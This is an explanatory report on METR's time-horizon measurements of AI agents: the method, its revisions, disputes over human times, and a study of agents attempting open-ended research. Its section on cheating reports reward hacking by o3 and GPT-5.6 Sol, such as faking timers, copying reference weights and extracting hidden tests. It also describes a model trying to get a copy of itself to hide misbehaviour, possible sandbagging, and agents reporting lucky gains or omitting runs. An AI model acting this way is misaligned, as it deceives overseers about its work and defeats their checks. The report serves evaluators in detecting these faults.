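Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025 with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, and most of the others come from HCAST, METR's collection of longer software tasks. The set also includes the seven RE-Bench problems. These examples show the range:

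| Task | Time for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Work out a conversion rule from example files and write a script for it | 56 minutes |
| Make a program that tests trading strategies 30 times as fast by writing GPU code | 8 hours |

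METR pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would. For times of two and eight hours, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8), or four hours, while the ordinary average is five. When METR has no successful human attempt at a task, a researcher estimates the time.

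The agent attempts every task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. RE-Bench problems have no natural pass mark, so Kwa and colleagues set it at the average score of human attempts that lasted seven to nine hours. They treated each of these problems as eight hours long.

METR then fits a logistic curve, which relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

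*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(ln *h* − ln *t*)</sup>)

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the length of the task, and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half. The slope β determines how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and β that best fit the agent's results. It gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

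Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, it is

*t*<sub>80</sub> = *h* × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>

On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two values determine the slope:

β = ln 4 / ln(289 / 27) = 1.386 / 2.371 = 0.585

The predicted success rate on an eight-hour task (480 minutes) is then 1 / (1 + (480 / 289)<sup>0.585</sup>), or 43%. The same calculation gives the rest of the curve:

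| Length of task | Predicted success of Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The odds of success fall by only about a third each time the length of the task doubles. An agent with a horizon of nearly five hours therefore fails more than a quarter of one-hour tasks but completes a third of the tasks that take a person two working days.

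### Success half the time and success four times in five

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was almost 11 times shorter.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that a graph of 50% horizons does not address reliability, which he considers the main weakness of generative AI. METR agrees that people cannot delegate every task shorter than the horizon, since some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. A 50% success rate may still be enough when failures are obvious and retrying is easy.

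Another attempt helps only if the agent's result varies from one try to the next. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which is close to its horizon on the original tasks. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results. A second attempt then raises the share of tasks completed from 50% to 58%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 67%. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on every task, a second attempt would raise the share to 75%.

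METR does not publish horizons for very high success rates because it lacks the data. It estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect agent would score 98%, so every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

The 80% horizon has its own problem, because METR's curve has a single slope for each model. This means results on very short tasks affect the estimates for very long ones. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) tried counting every task under 15 minutes as a success for Claude Opus 4.6. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. Occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the whole curve, which lengthened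 the 50% horizon and shortened the 80% one. Some of the large gap between the two horizons may therefore come from the shape of the curve.

### Two revisions and a faster trend

GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of about two seconds in 2019. Later models have reached much longer ones:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Version of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | January 2026 |
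| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | January 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | About 5 to 66 hours | After the March 2026 correction |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | | After the March 2026 correction |

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval for the length of task Opus 4.6 can complete. The upper end is about 13 times the lower end.

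In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. This brought the total to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also moved the tests to different software. The changes lowered GPT-4's horizon by 35%, raised GPT-5's by 55%, and raised Opus 4.5's from 289 minutes to 320, although the models themselves were the same. Comparing GPT-5's old value of 138 minutes with a later model's new value would therefore show apparent progress that came partly from the choice of tasks.

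In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The program had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% drop would take GPT-5's horizon from 214 minutes to about 171. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction, but the 320-minute figure for Opus 4.5 does not, so their ratio probably understates the gap between the two models.

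The January revision also changed the estimated rate of progress:

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set | Growth per year at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the first row combines old and new estimates. The doubling times also predate the March correction. The penalty had made strong models' horizons too long and tended to make weak models' horizons too short, so the newer doubling times are probably slightly too short.

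Progress seems to have sped up, because doubling times are shorter in the later periods on both sets of tasks. The size of the acceleration is much less certain. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, and the trend since 2024 is based on even fewer models.

Growth in different periods is also hard to compare because doubling times treat a tenfold increase as equally large wherever it occurs. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. A slight improvement can therefore move a model from 3 minutes to 30, whereas going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much greater improvement. The best models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so part of the fast growth in those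 years may be an artefact of the scale. The problem does not affect the more recent growth beyond an hour.

The improvement shows in how agents fail. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a GPT-4 model from November 2023 and 32 by o1, which came out about a year later. The GPT-4 agent kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of its failures, compared with 2 for o1. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too soon, which was also common among agents in PaperBench. However, o1's failures were on harder tasks, so the two sets are not strictly comparable.

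### Why the measure is near its ceiling

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model usually fails, and it has very few of these left for the best models. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. Most of the times for the longest tasks are researchers' estimates, not measured human times. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described the enlarged set as nearly saturated.

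METR's note on modelling assumptions shows how uncertain the results have become. It recalculated the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6, then the highest-scoring model, in several reasonable ways:

| Method | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected estimate | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Same slope for all models | A little over 8 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
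| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Using the same slope for all models predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's usual method did, so the lower value in that row deserves to be taken seriously. All the values are still within the confidence interval, and METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of formula.

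The adjustment for errors in task lengths is very rough, but it addresses a real problem. METR calculates that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths are especially likely to be too long, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to be among the longest. An agent that solves those tasks therefore looks better than it is.

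The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from RE-Bench. METR has published all five of the RE-Bench problems that remain in the set, and Opus 4.6 did far better on four of them than Opus 4.5 had:

| RE-Bench problem | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | 0% | 100% |
| Scaffolding for Rust CodeContest | 25% | 100% |
| Scaling Law Experiment | 25% | 86% |
| Fix Embedding | 50% | 100% |

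Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the model is very good at optimisation problems with a clear score. Either way, a few eight-hour problems account for nearly five hours of the model's twelve-hour time horizon.

In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR later gave another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, three different values and considered none of them robust. Marcus is right that the tasks can still separate models if one requires 80% success instead of 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at four hours, well within the range the tasks cover. But the 80% horizon depends heavily on the shape of the curve, so it is a poor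 replacement for the 50% one.

METR released a new version of its measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's view that progress remains fast and is becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new version includes more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than any in the original set. These additions raise the longest horizon METR can measure, but they also change what the horizon measures, much more than the January revision did, so the older values are not a safe baseline for judging newer models.

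### Disputes over the human times

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's results show almost nothing about whether AI could replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers.

METR's main reply to doubts about the data is that the trend matters more than any one horizon. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also be twice as long, and the doubling time would stay the same. Even errors that grew with task length would have a limited effect, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the paper's authors explained that the team had made about as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable,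 because good tasks and human attempts are very expensive.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent analysis from late November, supports METR's trend. It included the uncertainty in the times humans take, which METR's calculation treats as exact, and the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable, since a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

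One correction makes the agents look better. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, the agents' time horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The true increase is probably smaller, since some people failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

The trend could also be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short relative to those for easier tasks, so METR would underestimate the horizons of recent models, and progress would be faster than it appears. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, has raised a related concern about the long tasks without human times. If the researchers' estimates for these tasks are consistently too high or too low, METR could be wrong about how much progress accelerated in 2025.

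These checks do not address the other half of Witkin's objection, because a trend can be steady and well measured on tasks that differ from ordinary work. METR acknowledges most of the differences he lists. Its tasks are scored automatically and involve no other people or AI systems, and few of them require careful use of limited resources or carry serious consequences for a single mistake.

Longer tasks are also not always harder for models. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer is a set of freelance programming jobs with real prices, which should roughly reflect the hours each job takes. METR reports that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success on it, and METR's note on limitations says its author still does not know why.

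### What a 16-hour horizon means for a researcher's work

Most of METR's 228 tasks are not research engineering. Of these, 66 are the very short software steps and 157 come from HCAST, which mixes software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Only the five RE-Bench problems are long pieces of machine-learning research engineering. A model could therefore gain several hours of horizon by improving only at cybersecurity, while a large improvement at training models might add little.

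Time horizons can differ greatly between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of task. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. At those ratios, a 16-hour horizon would shrink to between 10 and 24 minutes. Research engineering is much more like METR's software tasks than like operating a computer by screen, so its horizon is probably nearer to the headline value, but METR has not published a separate figure for it.

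Agents also do worse on messy tasks, such as those where they get no clear feedback or have to find information they weren't given. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 such features and found that, among tasks of similar length, agents had less success on the messier ones. They improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks, though. Even the messy tasks were scored automatically, and METR has since found that agents' results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

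The November update extends the test to work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Neither result is a time horizon, but designing an evaluation is much closer to a researcher's job than speeding up a trading program is.

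Familiarity with the code probably matters most when interpreting a time horizon in hours. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If the same ratio applied to a 16-hour task, a researcher who knew the project would finish it in roughly one to three hours. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would therefore have an even chance of completing work that takes that researcher a morning. The ratio would be smaller for new projects, where nobody has a head start, and for long training runs, which take as long for an expert as for a newcomer.

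Naam argues that data from inside AI companies show an even larger gap. By his account, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after his own adjustments) and about 9 minutes at Google. He calculates that estimates based on METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long. Familiarity might explain a factor of ten, leaving a factor of three or four. But the longer estimates come from extending METR's trend with a general index of AI capability, not from METR testing the models those companies used. Errors in that extrapolation could explain some of the remaining gap.

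A longer horizon also does not reduce a researcher's workload in proportion. METR's note on limitations says that if an agent needs help half as often, each remaining failure will probably be more complicated and take a person longer to fix. Suppose an agent needed help ten times in a project, for 15 minutes each time, and its successor needs help five times, for 30 minutes each time. The researcher still spends two and a half hours helping. METR says that measuring the time saved would require records of how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for the agent, checking its output and doing parts of the task themselves.

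## Cheating, noise and overstated reports in agents' results

Nearly all the measurements so far depend on an automatic score, which can make an agent look better than it is. The agent may have cheated, the best of many results may have been lucky, the model may already have known the solution, or the work may pass the tests without being good enough to use. Evaluators can check for each of these problems, and a published score is much more reliable if they have.

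### Cheating on RE-Bench

METR (2026) defines cheating in its tests as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. This is a form of reward hacking, raising the score without doing the intended task. METR found clear cases when it tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. In Optimize a Kernel, the RE-Bench problem about writing faster GPU code, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025). In some of these runs, it replaced the timing functions with ones that recorded a very short running time. Across all of METR's tasks, o3 attempted reward hacking in about 1% of runs. METR gave the successful hacks a score of zero.

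Undetected hacks distort results most when only the best attempt counts, because a hack often gets the highest score. If each attempt had a 5 in 24 chance of a successful hack, the chance of at least one in 16 attempts would be 1 − (19/24)<sup>16</sup>, or 98%. If each attempt had only a 1% chance, the chance of at least one in 16 would still be 15%.

An agent can cheat more simply on Optimize LLM Foundry, the problem about speeding up a fine-tuning script, by making the script copy the reference weights instead of training. The weights then match perfectly, and the script takes almost no time to run. RE-Bench scores this problem by the logarithm of the running time. With the times given earlier (300 seconds for the starting script and 94 for the reference solution), a script that copied the weights in five seconds would have a normalised score of 3.5.

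*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results* describes a one-week project that ran o3 on this problem ten times. A language model judged that o3 had cheated in all ten runs, in line with METR's rate of almost 100%. Telling o3 not to copy the reference model made no difference. Warning it that cheating would lead to disqualification cut the number to three in ten, but when the task was instead written like a message from a colleague, o3 went back to cheating. The author had tested the judge on only a few examples, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the drop from ten to three is probably not due to chance. A cheating rate therefore depends on the instructions as well as the model.

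The failed instruction also suggests that o3 did not simply misunderstand the task. METR reached the same conclusion about the models it tested by monitoring their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that the models recognised that users did not want this behaviour and cheated anyway.

Since instructions are not enough, evaluators also have to protect the scoring program. In its speedrun test, METR let agents edit only one file. Separate programs that the agents could not change ran the timer and calculated the loss, and another check confirmed that the model was untrained when the clock started. METR added these protections after agents tried to cheat in earlier versions of the task.

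### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes little difference to a model's time horizon when cheating is rare. But in June 2026, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, the agent hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% horizon in three ways:

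| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | |

The way METR counts cheating can greatly change an agent's measured success rate. Suppose an agent attempts a long task eight times. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly twice and cheats four times. Its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR excludes the attempts with cheating, and 75% if cheating counts as success.

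Counting cheating as failure assumes that the agent could not have done the task honestly, which may be wrong. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave METR no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Leaving them out also favours the model if it cheats mainly on tasks it cannot solve. Counting cheating as success gives the agent credit for work it did not do, and the result is far above 16 hours, the limit of what METR can measure reliably. If METR missed some successful cheating, the estimates of 11.3 and 71 hours are both too high, because the missed attempts counted as successes.

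METR therefore considers none of the three values robust. The 11.3-hour value best reflects what the agent achieved within the rules, but it may understate what the model could do. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test results, which OpenAI supplied, so the conclusion is less independent than a horizon measurement would have been.

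A later model might be caught cheating less often without cheating less. OpenAI told METR of incidents that included a model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR worries that further training could make models better at avoiding detection.

### Picking a winner from noise

An agent can also report a false gain without breaking any rule. In METR's speedrun test, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did this by keeping the best of many noisy timings.

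Suppose an agent tests 20 changes that have no effect, running each one once. If the times follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the fastest will on average look 1.87 standard deviations better than the baseline. The standard deviation measures how much the times typically vary. For a script that takes 85 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of half a second, that is an apparent gain of about 0.9 seconds. The gain grows with the number of changes:

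| Useless changes tried | Average lead of the best one | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 5 | 1.16 standard deviations | 0.7% |
| 20 | 1.87 standard deviations | 1.1% |
| 100 | 2.51 standard deviations | 1.5% |
| 650 | 3.1 standard deviations | 1.8% |

In METR's speedrun test, GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, and its confirmed gain was only about 1%. When an agent picks the best of many noisy results, a useless change can look like an improvement. Averaging several runs of each variant reduces this error. With eight runs each instead of one, the apparent gain from the best of 20 useless changes drops from 1.1% to 0.4%. An ordinary significance test is not enough if the agent applies it to every change and reports only the winner, because a test that wrongly passes 5% of useless changes has a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20.

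The remedy is to rerun the winner and ignore the times used to select it. A change that won by luck should average about 85 seconds in the new runs, the same as the baseline. With 40 new runs each of the winner and the baseline, the standard error of the difference is 0.5 × √(2/40), or about 0.11 seconds, so a real gain of 0.9 seconds would be obvious. METR's reruns exposed the two false gains in the speedrun, where 40 runs of the script take less than an hour and cost about $20. Few evaluators could afford the same check for a training run that takes days.

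When models are compared on a fixed set of questions, checking whether the top scorer is really better requires new questions, because a rerun on the same ones can repeat a lucky result. The agent in the Gemma project compared its models on 150 programming problems. If it had compared 20 equally good models, each able to solve 37% of such problems, the best would have scored about 44% on average, assuming that their errors were independent. That model would probably score about 44% on the same problems again, because it happened to suit them, but about 37% on new ones.

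Evaluators also need logs of every run, including those the agent discarded, because Epoch AI found that an agent's report may leave out its repeated runs.

### Solutions the model has already seen

A score can also be too high because of contamination, meaning that the solutions were in the model's training data. If a model can solve 30% of a test's problems on its own but has memorised the solutions to 20% of them, it will score 44%, because it gets the memorised 20% right and solves 30% of the other 80%.

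Contamination can be hard to prove. In the trial runs that METR started from a 2024 speedrun record, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known improvements. GPT-5.5 never mentioned remembering anything, but several of its changes were very similar to those in later records. METR could not tell whether the model had remembered those changes or found them itself.

METR also asked the models about recent records. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 could name several that came after the starting point of the trial runs. For the main test, which started from record 78, even Opus 4.8 passed this check, although its training data extends to May 2026, two months after that record. The check is useful but not conclusive, because a model might use something it has seen without being able to name it.

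An agent with internet access can also look up a solution during the test. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent working on problems from public software projects found the human solution on GitHub in several runs. METR excluded those runs, then checked all the other runs on the same problems and found a few more.

Unpublished problems are the best protection against agents recalling or looking up solutions, because the solutions are in neither the training data nor on the internet. But these problems are expensive to make, and publishing them so others can check the test removes the protection for future models. A cheaper option is to use problems newer than the model's training data and turn off internet access, though the next model may have seen those problems.

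A developer can train a model on the same kind of problem even without the solutions. METR notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it trains models on the speedrun. A model trained that way could find real improvements to the speedrun and still do much worse on an unfamiliar research problem.

### Code that passes tests but is not ready to use

Even an honest solution that passes every test may not be good enough to use. In a 2025 study, METR tested an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent passed the maintainers' automatic tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points).

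METR staff then reviewed 15 of the solutions, each for a different task, and judged that none was ready to add to the project. Four of the 15 had passed the automatic tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one. The maintainers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average, so the agent might still have saved them time, but METR describes its estimates as very rough.

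METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) provides better evidence, because the projects' maintainers judged the code. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and 265 of those solutions had passed the automatic tests. The agents ran on five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written solutions, and they did not know whether a human or an AI had written each solution.

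The projects had previously accepted all 47 human solutions, but this time the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points lower than the test score.

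The adjustment is uncertain because the 68% comes from only 47 human solutions. That gives it a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's confidence intervals don't account for. If the true rate were 55%, a model with 34% of its solutions accepted would have an adjusted rate of 62%.

Some of the rejected solutions did not fix the problem or broke other code, while others were merely badly written or ignored the project's conventions. METR does not treat the result as a limit on what the models can do, because the agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually get comments and revise their work. METR also found weak evidence that test scores were rising faster than the share of solutions that maintainers accepted, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when it included only the best model at each time.

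Both studies concern ordinary software. A script for one experiment rarely needs formal documentation, so some of these rejections would not matter in research. Code that passes its tests but does not do its main job matters more, because it can produce a wrong result that looks like a finding.

### Scores that are too low

Automatic tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that a test taken from a real software project may be too strict because its author wrote it to check one particular solution. To look for such cases, METR had maintainers review 31 AI solutions, covering 27 problems, that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid solution for only one problem. In that small sample, the tests were much more likely to pass unusable work than to reject good work.

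A weak scaffold or a small budget can make an agent look much less capable than it is. METR used a basic scaffold in its 2025 study and warns that a better one might have produced substantially better results. In METR's speedrun test, newer models improved by roughly the same amount each time spending doubled, into the thousands of dollars, so a $500 limit would have missed the gains from three doublings, up to $4,000.

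A model might also deliberately do worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. METR saw no sign of this in o3's outputs, but OpenAI notes that the outputs might not reveal it. When METR later tested GPT-5, it also had an AI system review the model's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that sandbagging was unlikely.

### Checks to look for

| Fault | Usual effect on the score | Check by the evaluators |
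|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Too high | Protect the scoring program, read the logs, and report how cheating counts |
| Selection from noise | Too high | Run the best result again, or test it on new questions |
| Contamination | Too high | Use unpublished problems, or ask the model what it knows about the solutions |
| Tests that miss defects | Too high | Have people who would use the work judge a sample of what passes |
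| Tests that are too strict | Too low | Have the same people judge a sample of what fails |
| Weak scaffold | Too low | Try more than one scaffold |
| Small budget | Too low | Report how the score changes with spending |

METR's speedrun result for Claude Opus 4.8, a gain of about 1.5%, passes most of these checks. METR protected the timer, reran the improvements, asked the model about later records, had the contest's maintainer review the changes, and reported the gains at budgets up to $10,000. But the result comes from one run with one scaffold, so it does not show how much a second run would differ.

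## Open-ended research questions and the points where agents stall

Even well-checked scores cover only tasks that can be scored. A researcher working on an open question has no score to consult when choosing an experiment, interpreting a surprising result or deciding to give up on an idea. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on this kind of work with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of a finished paper and had the paper's authors, who knew the question very well, grade the result. The paper was unpublished, so the agent could not look up the answer or remember it from training.

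### Two questions from unpublished papers

Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. One is about personas, which are stable patterns of behaviour in language models, such as being formal or cheerful. Fine-tuning a model to be more cheerful changes its weights, and researchers can treat that change as a direction. The agent had to find out whether developers could use these directions to measure, combine and control personas, and whether the directions also affect behaviour that the training did not target.

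The other paper concerns TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables such as hospital records. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the old. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops, but not when the data change harmlessly. The alarm had to work before anyone knows the right answers, and it had to use some property specific to this type of model.

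Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with the open-source scaffold OpenClaw. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model fees, separate credit for GPUs, and internet access. It could use three outside AI reviewing tools and hand parts of the work to subagents (other copies of the model), one of which acted as a referee and saw only the finished paper. Kirgis and colleagues intervened three times, to fix a bug in OpenClaw, to extend the deadline from five days to six, and to ask for a more readable rewrite.

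The authors of the original papers rejected both results:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

The agents ran hundreds of experiments and handled nearly every technical fault themselves, so the engineering was not the problem. In the TabPFN run, four rented GPU machines kept crashing until the agent traced the fault to a missing system directory. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues had asked 12 of their co-authors whether an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve, and nine of the 11 who answered expected that one would.

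Both graders also thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The personas agent even made the mildly surprising finding that training a model only on the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave in unrelated situations, although training on the harmful answers themselves can.

### Where the two projects went wrong

Both agents treated weak evidence as conclusive. The personas agent planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours, but after a quick test of one method gave some positive results, the agent ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The TabPFN agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked well as an alarm, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, confirmed from experience that those signals do not work, but called the general conclusion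 a "proof by example".

The agents could run a specific experiment when a reviewer asked for it, but they did little about objections to the whole design. After an early AI review gave the personas paper 3 out of 10, the agent ran the stronger experiments the reviewer wanted. A later comparison with a rival method overturned the paper's main claim. But the agent's own referee also objected that the five traits studied were hand-picked and made the "friendliest possible case". David Africa, who graded the paper, criticised the same choice. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents gave such objections no more weight than minor ones and answered them by adding caveats. The caveats probably made the paper worse, since Africa found the writing "dense and heavily hedged".

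The agents rarely started over when an approach failed. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but it spent them on a paper about its negative result instead of trying another approach. The paper received a "weak reject" in each of ten rounds of AI review. The task may have encouraged this behaviour, because it required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had found no answer. The agent could have asked a subagent to start again without telling it about the failed attempts, but the agents seldom used subagents for that.

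The agents spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000 budgets, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, although Kirgis and colleagues had encouraged them to use the rest. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own referee had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models are poor at estimating how much they can do in an hour, because they learn from human data but work much faster than people. A person might reasonably stop when a few hours remain, but an agent could read and edit the paper hundreds of times in those hours.

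Both agents acknowledged their instructions early on but later ignored some. NeurIPS allows nine pages, and both papers ran onto a tenth, so the conference would have rejected them without review. Each agent also had one paid credit for the strongest reviewing tool, but only one agent used it. Kirgis and colleagues think the instructions lost their effect as the scaffold repeatedly compressed the agents' history.

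But the agents were fairly honest. They dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and they reported negative results. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five.

### The same task with GPT-5.6 Sol

To find out whether OpenClaw was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex scaffold. The scaffold restarted the agent whenever it stopped early and gave it a new AI review each time. The agent again ran experiments that were too small to support a conclusion, and it made no new contribution. Kirgis and colleagues report no grade from the original authors for this run. GPT-5.6 Sol's one improvement was that it found and used a real dataset that had changed over time or between settings, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on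 artificial changes.

GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite budgeting mistake. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly and only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. How an agent misuses its budget therefore seems to depend on the model and scaffold, but both agents' work had weak experiments and lacked new ideas.

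### How far two rejections can be trusted

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail. The median survey respondent gave an agent a 30% chance of earning at least a weak accept. If that estimate were right, both papers would still fail 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). The logs are more informative than the two grades because similar mistakes appear in every run, including two pilot runs in which Opus 4.8 worked without extended reasoning.

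The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Africa commented, in an aside he said he would leave out of a real review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". A blind reviewer could not have marked the paper down for that. But most of the criticism was about faults that do not depend on the grader's preferred approach, such as unjustified data and conclusions that did not follow. The AI reviewers, which had no competing paper, raised many of the same points.

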